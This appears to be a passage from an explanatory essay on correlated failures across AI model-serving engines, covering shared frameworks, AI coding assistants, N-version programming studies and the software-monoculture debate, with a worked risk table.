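Developers can lose diversity without noticing. When they reuse one engine's code in another, they also reuse its flaws, as happened with the unsafe message code in six projects. A shared framework also introduces the same flaws into engines whose own code is entirely different. Suppose two engines are each faulty 1 percent of the time, and half of those faults come from PyTorch, which both use. Both are then faulty at least 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent if their faults were independent. Using these two engines instead of two copies of one would therefore halve the risk of both being faulty, at best.

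AI coding assistants are a newer reason that different software can fail together. If the developers of two engines ask the same assistant for the same function, they get the kind of versions that did worst in Nogueira and colleagues' test. Using different programming languages would help only a little. Different assistants can also make the same error, as the geometry mistake found by Ron and colleagues suggests.

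Testing can also miss the faults that make different versions fail together. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find these faults. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

They also argue that the UCLA team made its versions alike by trying to make them comparable. Its programmers had to follow a 64-page specification and output particular intermediate results in a set order. Developers of serving engines face similar pressure, because customers want to replace one engine with another without changing anything else. Developers who adjust a new engine until its answers match those of an established one may also copy the established engine's mistakes.

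### One system or many?

Security experts had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in the early 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) were spreading through huge numbers of nearly identical machines. Critics compared this software monoculture to a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Defenders of uniformity replied that an organization can patch, test and understand one system better than five, and that every additional system gives attackers another place to look for a flaw.

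Widely shared AI software can spread both compromises and fixes. Malware in LiteLLM spread within hours because the package was popular. PyTorch was also popular, so a single release could repair the restricted loading mode for everyone who upgraded.

The two sides were worried about different events, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each engine has a 10 percent chance of a serious security flaw in a given year, independently of the others.

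| | One engine on all servers | Three engines, each on a third of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some servers are exposed | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that all servers are exposed | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average share of servers exposed | 10% | 10% |

For a hospital that needs at least one working chatbot, the second row matters, and there three engines are a hundred times better than one. The first row matters for a company whose servers can all read the same customer database. An attacker needs only one way in, so running three engines makes a break-in almost three times as likely. The company must also follow three sets of warnings, and a thief could steal passwords from any of three publishers.

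The 0.1 percent chance that every server is exposed is the least reliable number in the table. If half of each engine's risk came from a framework that all three share, that chance would be at least 5 percent. The chance that some servers are exposed would be about 19 percent, still nearly double the figure for one engine. Sharing a framework thus removes most of the benefit of running three engines, while much of the added risk that some servers are exposed remains.
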